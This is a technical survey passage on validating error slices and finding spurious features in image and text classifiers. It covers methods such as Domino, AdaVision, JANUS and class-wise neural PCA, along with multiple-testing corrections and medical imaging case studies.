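Another approach uses the model's ordinary errors instead of planted ones and tests whether a method can predict where more will occur. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) did this for text classifiers, which most work on slice discovery had not covered. Its benchmark, DEIM, comes with a method called Edisa, which is closely related to Domino.

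Edisa replaces the true label in Domino's mixture model with an "error distance", the correct answer minus the predicted probabilities. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that an ungrammatical sentence is grammatical. With the probabilities in the order (grammatical, ungrammatical), the correct answer is (0, 1), the prediction is (0.9, 0.1) and the error distance is (−0.9, 0.9). A less confident mistake gives values closer to zero, so Edisa can distinguish slightly wrong predictions from confidently wrong ones. Hua and colleagues found Edisa easier to tune than Domino because a wider range of settings worked well.

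The benchmark has three parts:

1. Edisa forms slices on labelled validation texts, then assigns new texts to them without seeing their labels, by summing over the possible error distances. It flags a text if its slice had low accuracy on the validation set. The score depends on whether the classifier really got the flagged texts wrong.
2. For each error slice, linguistic tools look for features that are unusually common in it. The list has 38 features, including sentence length, negation, comparatives and the nationality of people mentioned.
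3. The researchers use the flagged texts to improve the classifier's results, for example by reversing its predictions on them.

One group of errors consisted of sentences with misplaced prepositions, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on", which the classifier accepted as grammatical. Another involved faulty superlatives, such as "a most kind answer".

Reversing predictions is a demanding test because, with two classes, it raises accuracy only if the classifier is wrong on more than half of the flagged texts. Hua and colleagues report that Edisa selects error-prone texts accurately and that acting on its flags improves performance without retraining the classifier. However, DEIM can't measure how many of the classifier's natural error slices Edisa missed. Edisa also has to learn each pattern from labelled mistakes before it can flag new cases.

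### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have higher reported scores than Domino on Domino's benchmark, but Domino's own scores vary between papers. On natural images, its precision-at-10 in Wang and colleagues' evaluation differs by 8 to 13 points from the figures in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, and the two evaluations disagree about whether rare or correlation slices are easier to find. A new method's reported advantage is often no larger than this difference, so comparisons across papers are unreliable.

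Precision-at-10 also covers only the ten examples a method ranks highest for a slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* also reports average precision, which combines precision at different depths of the ranking. On noisy-label slices, Domino scores 0.52 on precision-at-10 and 0.31 on average precision, while MCSD scores 0.61 and 0.38.

In their 2026 comparison, Konforti and colleagues also ran the methods other than CB-SLICE on ordinary networks. Each dataset has two known error slices. Each cell shows precision-at-10, followed by the share of the whole returned slice that belongs to the matching true slice.

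| Method | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs | Cats and dogs | Sums of two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53; 0.05 | 0.61; 0.49 | 0.75; 0.58 | 0.44; 0.14 |
| GEORGE | 0.34; 0.15 | 0.55; 0.20 | 0.64; 0.26 | 0.33; 0.23 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25; 0.25 | 0.60; 0.58 | 0.40; 0.34 | 0.55; 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05; 0.05 | 0.25; 0.10 | 0.07; 0.11 | 0.00; 0.01 |
| k-means | 0.05; 0.05 | 0.20; 0.20 | 0.12; 0.13 | 0.05; 0.05 |

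Spotlight, which found 79% of the planted slices in SpotCheck, does no better here than plain k-means on most of the datasets. Konforti and colleagues suggest that a high loss isn't enough to tell different failures apart. Tuning may also have contributed to the weaker result, because they chose the number of slices by silhouette score rather than from the known answers. The datasets and measures also differ from SpotCheck's, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

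On Waterbirds, about half of Domino's ten top-ranked images belonged to the true slice, which might be enough for a person to notice the unusual background. But only 5% of the whole returned slice did, so a developer who measured the error rate on it, or retrained the classifier on it, would be working almost entirely with images from outside the true slice.

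## How often a discovered slice proves real

Without planted errors, nobody can count the slices a method misses, but a tester can still check each slice it returns by measuring the error rate on inputs that fit a written description of that slice. In most evaluations of slice discovery, researchers skip this step. They look at a few images from each slice, name what the images share and treat that name as the finding.

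### Sixty slices and fifteen people

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether such names are right. They trained a small image network (ResNet-18) to recognise objects in COCO photographs, without planting any errors, and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random samples of the images in which the network had missed the object. The random samples represented what a developer would see by looking through the mistakes without a slicing tool.

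Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 of the 60 slices without knowing which method had produced them. Each slice was shown as a page of 20 images with the network's errors outlined in red. For each one, the student described one group on which the network might do badly and marked the images that fit. Three students saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

Johnson and colleagues then checked each hypothesis:

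1. They used CLIP to rank the test images of that object by similarity to the student's description.
2. They looked through the 80 closest images and kept up to 40 that fit, following a written labelling guide. While labelling, they did not know which method the slice came from or how often the network was wrong on the images.
3. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the 100 images closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli".

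A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the described group. By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's slices were correct, 49% of those from PlaneSpot's, and 35% of those from random errors. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. Someone who reads 20 unsorted mistakes therefore guesses right about a third of the time, which is the baseline for judging the other two figures.

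These percentages leave out 44 of the 180 hypotheses, for which the team found fewer than 15 matching images. The published totals imply that 32 of 44 tested hypotheses were correct for Domino, 20 of 41 for PlaneSpot and 18 of 51 for random errors. If every dropped hypothesis were wrong, the rates would be 53%, 33% and 30%, out of 60 hypotheses each. The dropped hypotheses describe groups that are rare in the data or hard to retrieve, and rare groups are among those testers most want to find.

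The significance tests probably overstate the certainty as well. They treat each hypothesis as a separate observation, but three hypotheses about one slice are likely to succeed or fail together. Each method contributed only 20 slices, all from one network.

The choice of comparison images makes a large difference. Johnson and colleagues repeated the check in two other ways, with these shares of correct hypotheses:

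| How the team measured the gap | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the images closest to the object's name | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Compare with all images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Retrieve images that fit the description better than the object's name, and compare with all images | 48% | 67% | 89% |

CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highest. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the images closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all broccoli images. A group with 65% accuracy would therefore count as a correct hypothesis in the first row, even though the network does better on it than on broccoli in general. But the images retrieved for a student's description are probably also clearer than average, so comparing them with other retrieved images is a reasonable correction.

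In a trial with five descriptions, 75% of the images returned by the retrieval method in the last row fit the description, compared with 48% for the ordinary method. The network was right on 30% of the fitting images from the new method and 47% of those from the ordinary one, so the measured error rate for the same descriptions depended on the retrieval method. The methods rank in the same order in all three rows, so Domino's advantage over random errors seems reliable, but its success rate could be from about half to nearly nine in ten.

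All of these rates may also be too high because the images used for checking came from the same test set that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched. An error that helped form a slice could therefore also count as evidence for the hypothesis about it.

### Why a convincing slice can be false

Students found slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fit about 13 of the 20 images on average, compared with 9 for random errors. But how well a description fit its slice did not predict whether the description was correct. Of the descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

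This makes sense given how the methods choose images. In the earlier zebra example, a model that was right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people appeared to always fail on them, because the method had gathered only its errors. If the dataset has 200 such photographs, the 20 errors are enough to fill the page that a student sees. With 2,000 photographs, a model that is right on 99% of them would also make 20 errors, which could fill the same page.

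A method that looks for similar inputs with high error is likely to pick a biased sample from any common group. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the tools being built to return high-error subsets. If a description fits a slice, a tester knows that the errors have something in common, but not how many correct answers share it, since the method may have left those out.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) responds by using slice discovery only to propose hypotheses. A second tool, SemSlicer, then gathers all the examples that meet a written criterion, so that the tester can measure the error rate on the complete group. Konforti and colleagues defend small, pure slices, arguing that they can isolate a specific failure inside a broad group. Both positions are reasonable, because a pure slice makes it easier to think of a hypothesis, but testing it requires a representative sample of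 the group.

People also read the same slice differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza, and all three differed for 30%. Agreement was this low even though two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. When people disagree, testing each reading as a separate hypothesis is more useful than arguing about what the slice means.

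### Testing descriptions on images from outside

A stricter check uses images that were not used in the search. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) applied this check to descriptions from Domino and from their own tool, AdaVision, in which a person directs the search.

An AdaVision user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images paired with text. The model under test labels the pictures, and the user marks some of its answers as passes or failures. The next round of retrieval combines the description with the embeddings of up to three marked images, preferring failures, so the results move towards pictures the model is likely to get wrong. Between rounds, the language model GPT-3 suggests new descriptions based on those that have produced many failures.

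For the comparison, each method supplied five descriptions for each of six ImageNet classes, including bananas, brooms and candles. Gao and colleagues retrieved new pictures for each description and checked the first 50 that fit, excluding any that AdaVision users had already seen. They counted an answer as a failure only if the model named something not in the picture. Domino appears twice because the team wrote its captions both by filling in templates and with a captioning model.

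| Source of the descriptions | Failures of a large network (ViT-H/14) | Failures of a smaller network (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| The class name alone | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, template captions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Domino's descriptions led to more failures than the class names alone, so they contained some information. But the increase was only 5 to 10 points, below the 20-point standard Johnson and colleagues later used. The table also leaves out captions that made no sense or did not mention the class, which were 61.6% of the template captions and 33.3% of those from the captioning model.

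One of the sensible captions described a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom, but the large network failed on only 10% of new pictures matching that description. Gao and colleagues suggest that a caption can describe a group of failures correctly and still omit what caused them.

This is a much worse result for Domino than 73%. Part of the difference is probably that students wrote the descriptions in one study and software wrote them in the other. The large network also made very few mistakes to cluster. It was about 90% accurate on bananas and brooms, so the five descriptions for each class had to come from around five errors among 50 validation images. The network that Johnson and colleagues studied missed 17% to 42% of the objects in each class. Clustering a model's errors may become less useful as the model gets better on its test set.

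AdaVision had some advantages in the comparison. A person had spent about 20 minutes on each class, the team kept the five descriptions with the most failures, and the search and the test drew on the same image collection. However, a further test with pictures from Google Images had a similar result, and the large network failed on 23.3% of them. This is good evidence that AdaVision's groups are real weaknesses, although AdaVision relies on CLIP, GPT-3 and the user's judgement rather than the model's activations.

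In a separate study, 40 people used AdaVision to test an image classifier, an object detector and a captioning model. They found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a version that retrieved images from the description alone. Twelve found at least two distinct groups of failures with AdaVision, compared with one using the simpler version. The detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow, and the classifier tended to predict "microwave" for images with a kitchen counter.

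Retraining on 20 images from each AdaVision group raised the large network's accuracy on new images from those groups from 72.6% to 91.2%. Retraining on the same number of ordinary pictures of the six objects raised it to 82.5%. About half of the improvement therefore did not depend on finding the right groups, so a successful repair is only weak evidence that a description was correct.

### Chance findings and small samples

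Even without any bias towards errors, a search through many groups will find some that look bad by luck. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% everywhere, and a method divides its test data into 100 clusters of 25 images. The chance that a given cluster contains 10 or more errors is

P(errors ≥ 10) = Σ C(25, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 25 ≈ 0.017

On average, about 1.7 of the 100 clusters will therefore have an accuracy of 60% or less, although nothing is wrong with any of them. The chance of at least one such cluster is over 80%. A person shown the worst cluster may well find something its images share, particularly if the clustering has grouped similar images.

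Measuring a described group on a few new images is also imprecise. If a model is right on half of the images, the 95% margin of error is about 25 points either way with 15 images and about 15 points with 40. Reducing it to 5 points takes roughly 385 images. The groups in the study by Johnson and colleagues had between 15 and 40 images. Suppose the network scored 50% on such a group and 80% on the 100 comparison images. The true gap could plausibly be from 4 to 56 points if the group had 15 images, and from 13 to 47 if it had 40. Some of the hypotheses they counted as correct will therefore have passed by chance, and some they counted as incorrect will describe real weaknesses.

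The usual way to correct for testing many groups is to require stronger evidence for each one. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests, so with 100 tests and an overall rate of 5%, each test must meet a threshold of 0.05%. In the example above, a cluster would then need at least 13 errors out of 25. This rules out most false alarms but also most real findings. A cluster with a true accuracy of 60% would have that many errors only about 15% of the time.

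The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k·q/m, where m is the number of tests and q is the average share of false findings the tester will accept. It then keeps the first k findings. With 100 tests and q at 10%, the threshold for the third-ranked p-value is 0.003.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built this kind of control into a search tool called Slice Finder. It works on tables of data and defines each slice by column values, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". For each candidate it tests whether the average loss is higher inside the slice than outside, and it also requires a large enough effect size:

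φ = √2 · (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(σ²_inside + σ²_outside)

Here σ² is the variance of the losses. The significance test checks whether a difference exists, and φ measures its size relative to the spread of the losses. Both are necessary because a tiny difference can be highly significant in a large slice.

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg require the number of tests in advance, which is awkward when a person keeps exploring. Slice Finder instead uses alpha-investing. The search starts with a small amount of allowed error, each test uses some of it, and each significant result adds some back. This limits the ratio of expected false findings to expected total findings. Slice Finder tests large slices with few conditions first, on the assumption that these are more likely to be real.

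Chung and colleagues examined a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The largest problem slice contained 14,065 married people and had an effect size of 0.58. For comparison, they clustered similar records without using the model's losses, and those clusters had effect sizes near zero.

### How a strict audit of a language model turned out

A recent procedure called JANUS adds a second, separate test. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, start with a fixed list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. They split the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, they measure the difference in error rate between questions with and without each property. They then make decoys by shuffling the yes/no labels among the questions, which breaks any real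 link with the errors but keeps the group sizes.

If L real properties and K decoys compete, and R(τ) properties and D(τ) decoys show a difference of at least τ, the estimated share of false findings is

(L/K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

For example, suppose 6 of 10 properties and 10 of 200 decoys pass a threshold. Since 5% of decoys pass, the expected number of false findings among the 10 properties is 0.5, and the estimated false share of the 6 that passed is 0.5/6, or about 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least ten points in the same direction on the holdout set.

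Repantis and colleagues tried JANUS on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. They wrote 160 questions, some of which required a long chain of lookups across tables. The model got 65% of these wrong and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five involved the long chains, so those five probably reflect one weakness. On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, an ordinary slice-finding tool returned groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the patterns the team had listed.

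The errors may follow real patterns even though JANUS confirmed none. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. A difference had to be about 36 points to have an 80% chance of confirmation in samples like the first two, and about 46 points in samples like LongBench v2, which had 115 questions and 41 properties. When the simulations contained no real pattern, the holdout test cut the chance of at least one false report on the LongBench v2 setup from 23% to 8.5%. With Benjamini–Hochberg and the same holdout test, the chance was 1.4%, so this older correction seems safer than the decoys here.

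JANUS tests properties that someone has already listed, and it doesn't search activations. But its test also works for clusters, because a cluster's description is a yes/no property of an input too. The main lesson is that a few hundred labelled examples may be enough to suggest a hypothesis but too few to confirm anything except a very large weakness.

### Steps for a sound check

These results suggest a procedure for a tester who has a list of slices and wants to know which are real.

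1. **Keep some data out of the search.** The tester sets aside labelled inputs before running the slice discovery method and does not use them to choose its settings. If too little data is available, new inputs from another source can take their place, as in the Google Images test.
2. **Write the hypothesis down first.** This includes the description, rules for borderline cases and the smallest gap in accuracy that would matter. Johnson and colleagues had to decide, for instance, whether "people feeding a giraffe" includes people who stand near a giraffe without food. They settled such cases by looking at which images the student had marked.
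3. **Collect a representative sample.** Ideally, the tester takes a random sample of new inputs and labels every one that fits, whether or not the model gets it right. For a rare group this may be too expensive, and the tester has to retrieve likely matches. Running two retrieval methods then shows how much the result depends on the choice. The people who label the matches should not see the model's answers.
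4. **Look for counterexamples.** Johnson and colleagues recommend retrieving examples that contradict the hypothesis, since most tools retrieve more examples like those that suggested it. For "broccoli on pizza", useful cases would be pizzas on which the model does find the broccoli and other dishes on which it misses it. If it misses broccoli in most cooked dishes, pizza is too narrow a description.
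5. **Correct for every hypothesis tested.** The count should include hypotheses that failed and those dropped for lack of data. The tester reports the size of the gap with its margin of error, so that a reader can tell a small weakness from a poorly measured one.

A group that passes these steps is one on which the model really does worse, though the cause still has to be tested separately.

### Finding errors in object detectors

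Field studies rarely complete all of these steps. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for engineers who work on object detectors, networks that locate things such as cars in an image. The tool uses an outside vision-language model to embed each false alarm and missed object together with its surroundings, and clusters these errors. Language models then write an explanation of each cluster. Six engineers with experience in automated driving tried the tool on detectors for cars, people, chairs and dogs.

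The method returned 13 slices for the car detector. One contained errors at airports, where the detector mistook trucks and airplanes for cars. An engineer noticed that some of the supposed errors were labelling mistakes, where the detector had found cars that the human labeller missed. In another slice, mostly of motorcycles, only 12% of the detections were correct.

That 12% is an estimate, because the slices consist only of errors. Yan and colleagues then add correct detections that lie close enough to the slice's errors in the embedding space. If correctly detected cars with motorcycles lie slightly further away, they aren't counted, and the detector looks worse than it is.

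The engineers could also test their own ideas. One wondered whether snow made cars harder to detect and used a text search to build a *VISLIX* slice of snowy scenes. The search looks through the written explanations of errors, so it returns snowy scenes in which the detector failed. This is a quick way to see whether an idea is worth pursuing, but a proper test would start from all snowy scenes, including those in which the detector found every car.

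### Chest X-rays and skin images

The most complete follow-up of a discovered slice concerns chest X-rays. Earlier studies had found that networks were better at detecting some diseases in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), Olesen, Weng and colleagues looked for the reason by clustering a network's activations, separately for patients with and without each disease, and comparing the clusters on which the network performed best and worst.

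For pneumothorax, the clusters differed in how many X-rays showed a chest drain, and the network was consistently more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present. In one of the two datasets, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, which could make the network's errors differ by sex. Olesen and colleagues tested this by building test sets in which equal shares of men and women had drains. On these sets, the difference in AUROC between the sexes was no longer significant (p > 0.1, compared with p < 0.001 before).

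This test goes further than measuring a group's error rate because it removes the suspected cause and checks whether the effect shrinks. It doesn't prove the gap fell to zero, and the clusters also differed in the patients' other diseases. The role of drains was already known, but their link to the gap between men and women was new.

The same method suggested a shortcut the team hadn't known about. For atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, the clusters seemed to differ in whether the films showed heart monitor cables. The team labelled 100 films from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients without the disease, 95% of films in the worst cluster had cables, compared with 10% in the best. Among patients with the disease, 50% of films in the worst cluster had cables, compared with 99% in the best. This is the pattern expected if the network treats cables as a sign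 of the disease.

These differences are too large to be sampling error, so the cable hypothesis is well supported as an association. But the team thought of cables while looking at these same clusters and did not repeat the balancing test that the drain hypothesis passed. Cables may also accompany something else that the network responds to, such as how ill the patient is. A practical advantage of clustering is that the team knew where to look, so a few hundred labels were enough.

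A larger study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), measured how often clusters differ in accuracy. The researchers trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart, then clustered 22,281 test X-rays into 15 groups using embeddings from an outside model and the network's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups, and in 11 of them it differed significantly from accuracy on the rest of the data. Across 17 groups based on recorded information, such as age, sex and patient position, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% and differed significantly in 8.

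The group with 61% accuracy is less of a discovery than it seems. The network detected 98% of the enlarged hearts in this group but correctly classified only 2% of the normal ones, so it must have labelled almost every film positive. The accuracy was 61% because about 61% of the patients had an enlarged heart. The clustering used the network's predictions, so it could group films that the network had labelled positive even if they had little else in common. This group also had the only significant difference in AUROC.

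Bissoto and colleagues reported a result for skin images in 2025 that may have the same explanation. One group had 721 negative and 17 positive images, and the classifier was right on only 5% of the 738. Calling them all positive would have been right on 2.3%. Chance is not a plausible explanation with this many images, and a group with so many false alarms is well worth a doctor's attention. But the low accuracy alone does not show that the images share a visible feature that misleads the classifier.

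Accuracy can also differ between groups because the disease is more common in some than in others. The network was much better at recognising normal hearts than enlarged ones, so a group with few enlarged hearts will usually have higher accuracy. The share of enlarged hearts caught does not depend directly on how common they are, and it differed significantly in 7 of the 15 groups, which is better evidence of real weaknesses.

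Many of the groups were hard to explain. Bissoto and colleagues compared them with more than 80 recorded attributes, and the descriptions of seven groups still include the word "unknown". Two groups of films with support devices had similar descriptions, but the network detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. *Beyond Metadata* describes the same problem with earlier methods, which can find real differences that a clinician can't interpret.

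Small groups need extra caution because small samples tend to give extreme scores in both directions. Halimi and colleagues, who cluster the frequency spectra of X-rays, put all clusters with fewer than ten films into one outlier group. The network's AUROC on this group was often much lower than on the main clusters, but for two diseases in one Spanish dataset it was noticeably higher. Unusual spectra may affect the network in different ways, but sample size could also explain the differences. Comparing the outlier group with random groups of equal size, as they did to support their main result, would help to settle this.

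## Finding spurious features before they cause test errors

Suppose a classifier recognises hummingbirds partly by the feeders they visit. If every feeder in the test set has a hummingbird at it, relying on feeders causes no errors and may help when the bird is small or blurred, so slice discovery has no mistakes to group. The problem appears only when someone gives the classifier a photograph of an empty feeder. But as with chest drains, the network must represent feeders to use them, so a search of its activations can find the feature before anyone has seen an error.

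Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues ran such a search on all 1,000 ImageNet classes in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022). They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough by itself to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. Many spurious features are milder. A classifier that treats water as weak evidence for a boat does little damage if it still predicts "boat" only when a boat is present. People also use context to become more confident in what they see.

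Harmful features cause two kinds of error. In a class extension, the classifier assigns the class to images that don't belong to it, such as images of empty feeders. The other kind occurs when two classes share the feature. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats in the training images, so the classifier labels many fountains as fireboats. An ordinary test can reveal the errors on fountains, since fountains are an ImageNet class, but Neuhaus and colleagues point out that test performance can't reveal a class extension.

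### Splitting a class score into components

An ImageNet classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. The score for class k is a weighted sum of the last-layer activations g(x), plus a constant:

f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj g_j(x) + b_k

Class-wise neural PCA, the method of Neuhaus and colleagues, looks for patterns in the terms of this sum. For every training image of the class, it multiplies each activation by its weight, which gives a list ψ(x) of contributions to the score. It then subtracts the class average ψ̄ and applies principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction v₁ along which the lists vary most, then the direction v₂ at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is a component, and its contribution to the score of image x is

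α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (v_l · (ψ(x) − ψ̄))

The class score is then exactly

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + (sum of the entries of ψ̄) + b_k

The last two terms are the same for every image, so the α values account for all the differences in score between images. Suppose the constant part of the hummingbird score is 5. In a photograph of a bee on a feeder, the feeder component adds 6 and the other components together subtract 2, for a total of 9. If the score for "bee" is 7, the classifier answers "hummingbird". Without the feeder component, the hummingbird score would be 3 and the classifier would correctly answer "bee". These numbers are made up, but Neuhaus and colleagues did find photographs of bees on feeders that several networks labelled as hummingbirds.

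This decomposition avoids a problem with probes, which can pick up information that the model doesn't use. A component with a large α value changes the score by that amount, so the classifier uses it. Researchers still have to interpret what the component represents.

Looking for variation works well for features that appear in only some images of a class. The feeder was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images and partly visible in another 15%, and each group had its own component. However, a feature equally strong in every training image would cause no variation, so the method could miss it.

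### Ten thousand components in 13 hours

The network that Neuhaus and colleagues searched has 2,048 last-layer activations, and each class has as many components, far too many for a person to inspect. They took the 128 with the greatest variance and made a picture of each. An algorithm starts from a plain grey image and makes 200 small adjustments to raise the component's α value as much as possible within a fixed limit on the total change. This produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network, so they used an adversarially robust one, for which the pictures show recognisable objects.

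For each class, they kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. This step favours harmful features. If the network confidently classifies a picture of a feeder with no bird as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that prediction.

A machine learning researcher then looked at each component's picture, the five training images with the highest α values, and heatmaps of the regions responsible. The researcher marked a component as spurious if all three pointed to something other than the class object. Reviewing one class took about 45 seconds, so reviewing all 10,000 components took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person rejected 15. The remaining 322, about 3% of those inspected, came from 233 classes. They included graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

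The search used class labels for the training images but no test errors. The second person reviewed only the marked components, and so could catch false findings but not features that the first person overlooked.

### Checking the features on real photographs

A generated picture is weak evidence about how a classifier treats real scenes, so Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages by α value. They looked for photographs that showed the feature without the object but that the robust network and three ordinary ImageNet networks all assigned to the class. For the classes they illustrate, they found between 77 (hummingbird) and 179 (freight car) such photographs. Many of the hummingbird photographs showed red flowers because OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders. The team therefore also searched Flickr for feeders.

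The agreement between four networks suggests that these features come from the ImageNet training images rather than a quirk of the robust network. But the photographs can't show how often the networks fail, because the team kept only the failures.

To compare models, the team built Spurious ImageNet, a dataset that covers 100 of the features, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per feature. Two people had to agree that a photograph contained the feature and not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to predict the class. A model's score for each class is an AUROC, the chance that the model assigns the class a higher probability on a random test image of the object than on a random photograph with only the feature. The table shows averages over the 100 classes. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more classes.

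| Model | Training data | Used to select the photographs? | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Yes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | Yes | 0.802 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | No | 0.748 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | No | 0.851 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | No | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | No | 0.882 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | No | 0.917 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | No | 0.931 |

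Each selected photograph had to fool at least two of four networks, which lowers those networks' scores. Scores for other models are less affected by the selection. The ordinary ResNet-50, which was not used in the selection, gives the higher probability to the photograph without the object in about 15% of comparisons. ResNet-101 does worse. Even these figures probably overstate how often an arbitrary photograph of a feeder would cause an error, because networks trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes.

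In an additional test, the team avoided this selection by collecting ten photographs each of bird feeders, canalside buildings and American flags without using any model's predictions or the components. The robust network predicted the associated class (hummingbird, gondola or flagpole) for 21 of the 30. The sample is small and the test covers only the network in which the features were found, but the failure rate is too high to dismiss as a result of selection.

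A class can also have a high AUROC and many errors, because AUROC measures only how the two sets of images rank against each other. One strong network, a ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k, scored 0.93 for "quill" but assigned more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting to that class. For "puck", the score was 0.69 and the error rate was 100%. The puck is often tiny or invisible in the training images, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned what one looks like and instead recognises the ice hockey players and the rink.

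Training on ImageNet-21k probably helps because some of the features, such as flags and bird feeders, are separate classes in that dataset, so the network is trained to tell a flag from a flagpole. The benefit is uneven, and some classes still have an AUROC of only about 0.5 after further training on ordinary ImageNet.

### Removing a feature from the score

Since the components add up to the class score, a developer can subtract the spurious ones without retraining the network. Neuhaus and colleagues call this SpuFix:

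f_k^fixed(x) = f_k(x) − Σ max(α_l(x), 0), summed over the spurious components of class k

It removes only positive contributions, so a feeder can no longer raise the hummingbird score. On the robust network, the mean AUROC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and the AUROC for flagpoles from 0.279 to 0.819. ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. For some of the correct answers it lost, the network had relied on spurious features because cropping had removed the object from the test image.

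SpuFix also works on other networks. For each spurious component, it finds the direction in the new network's weighted activations that varies most closely with α over the class's training images, then removes positive contributions along that direction. The gains on these networks were smaller. VOLO-D5 improved from 0.882 to 0.907, and the ViT-B trained first on ImageNet-21k from 0.917 to 0.925, with almost no change in accuracy.

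The team used α values both to choose the photographs and to define the correction, which could make SpuFix look better than it is. But on the 30 photographs collected without using α values, wrong predictions for the associated class fell from 21 to 7. The correction can't help with features that nobody has marked, and it doesn't make the network better at recognising the puck.

### Judging single activations

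In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had already searched the same image collection one activation at a time, also using a robust network. They call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object without being part of it. For each class, they took the images that the network assigned to it, multiplied each activation's average over those images by its weight, and kept the five activations with the largest products.

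Singla and Feizi deliberately ignored errors at this step. Barlow, a slice discovery method described earlier, looks for activations associated with mistakes. Singla and Feizi note that it would find nothing if the classifier got every image right by using the background.

Five crowd workers judged each activation from its top five images and heatmaps, and the majority decided. In the first 232 classes, they judged 160 of 1,160 activations spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and reported that 630 of the 5,000 features judged were spurious, spread across 357 classes. In 15 classes, all five features were spurious. Some features, such as mountains, are spurious for one class (Alpine ibex) but core for another (valley), so a person has to judge each feature separately for each class.

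Salient ImageNet counts a feature as spurious if the highlighted region is mostly outside the object, whether or not the feature alone could trigger the class. Its 630 spurious features are therefore not evidence that its method finds more harmful features than neural PCA, which found 322. Its labels are also less reliable for spurious features than for core ones. When workers checked whether each activation highlighted the same thing across a larger set of images, 96.5% of core features passed, compared with 86.8% of spurious ones.

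Singla and Feizi test whether a classifier relies on a feature by adding noise to the highlighted region and measuring the fall in accuracy. For drakes, noise on any of the spurious regions lowered a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%. This is good evidence that the network relies on the spurious features, but noisy patches are unnatural, and the bird is still in the picture. The photographs in Spurious ImageNet test the more worrying case, in which the object is absent.

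Salient ImageNet lists no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute this partly to several activations in a class responding to similar images. For badgers, three of the five activations had the same top five images. For grooms, four activations showed similar images, yet workers labeled three of them spurious and one core. The PCA components that Neuhaus and colleagues use are orthogonal, so they overlap less. They still overlapped less when the team applied both methods to the same network with five candidates each. The count of 46 classes is a less fair comparison because the team built Spurious ImageNet from features their own method had found.

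### Clustering explanations of correct answers

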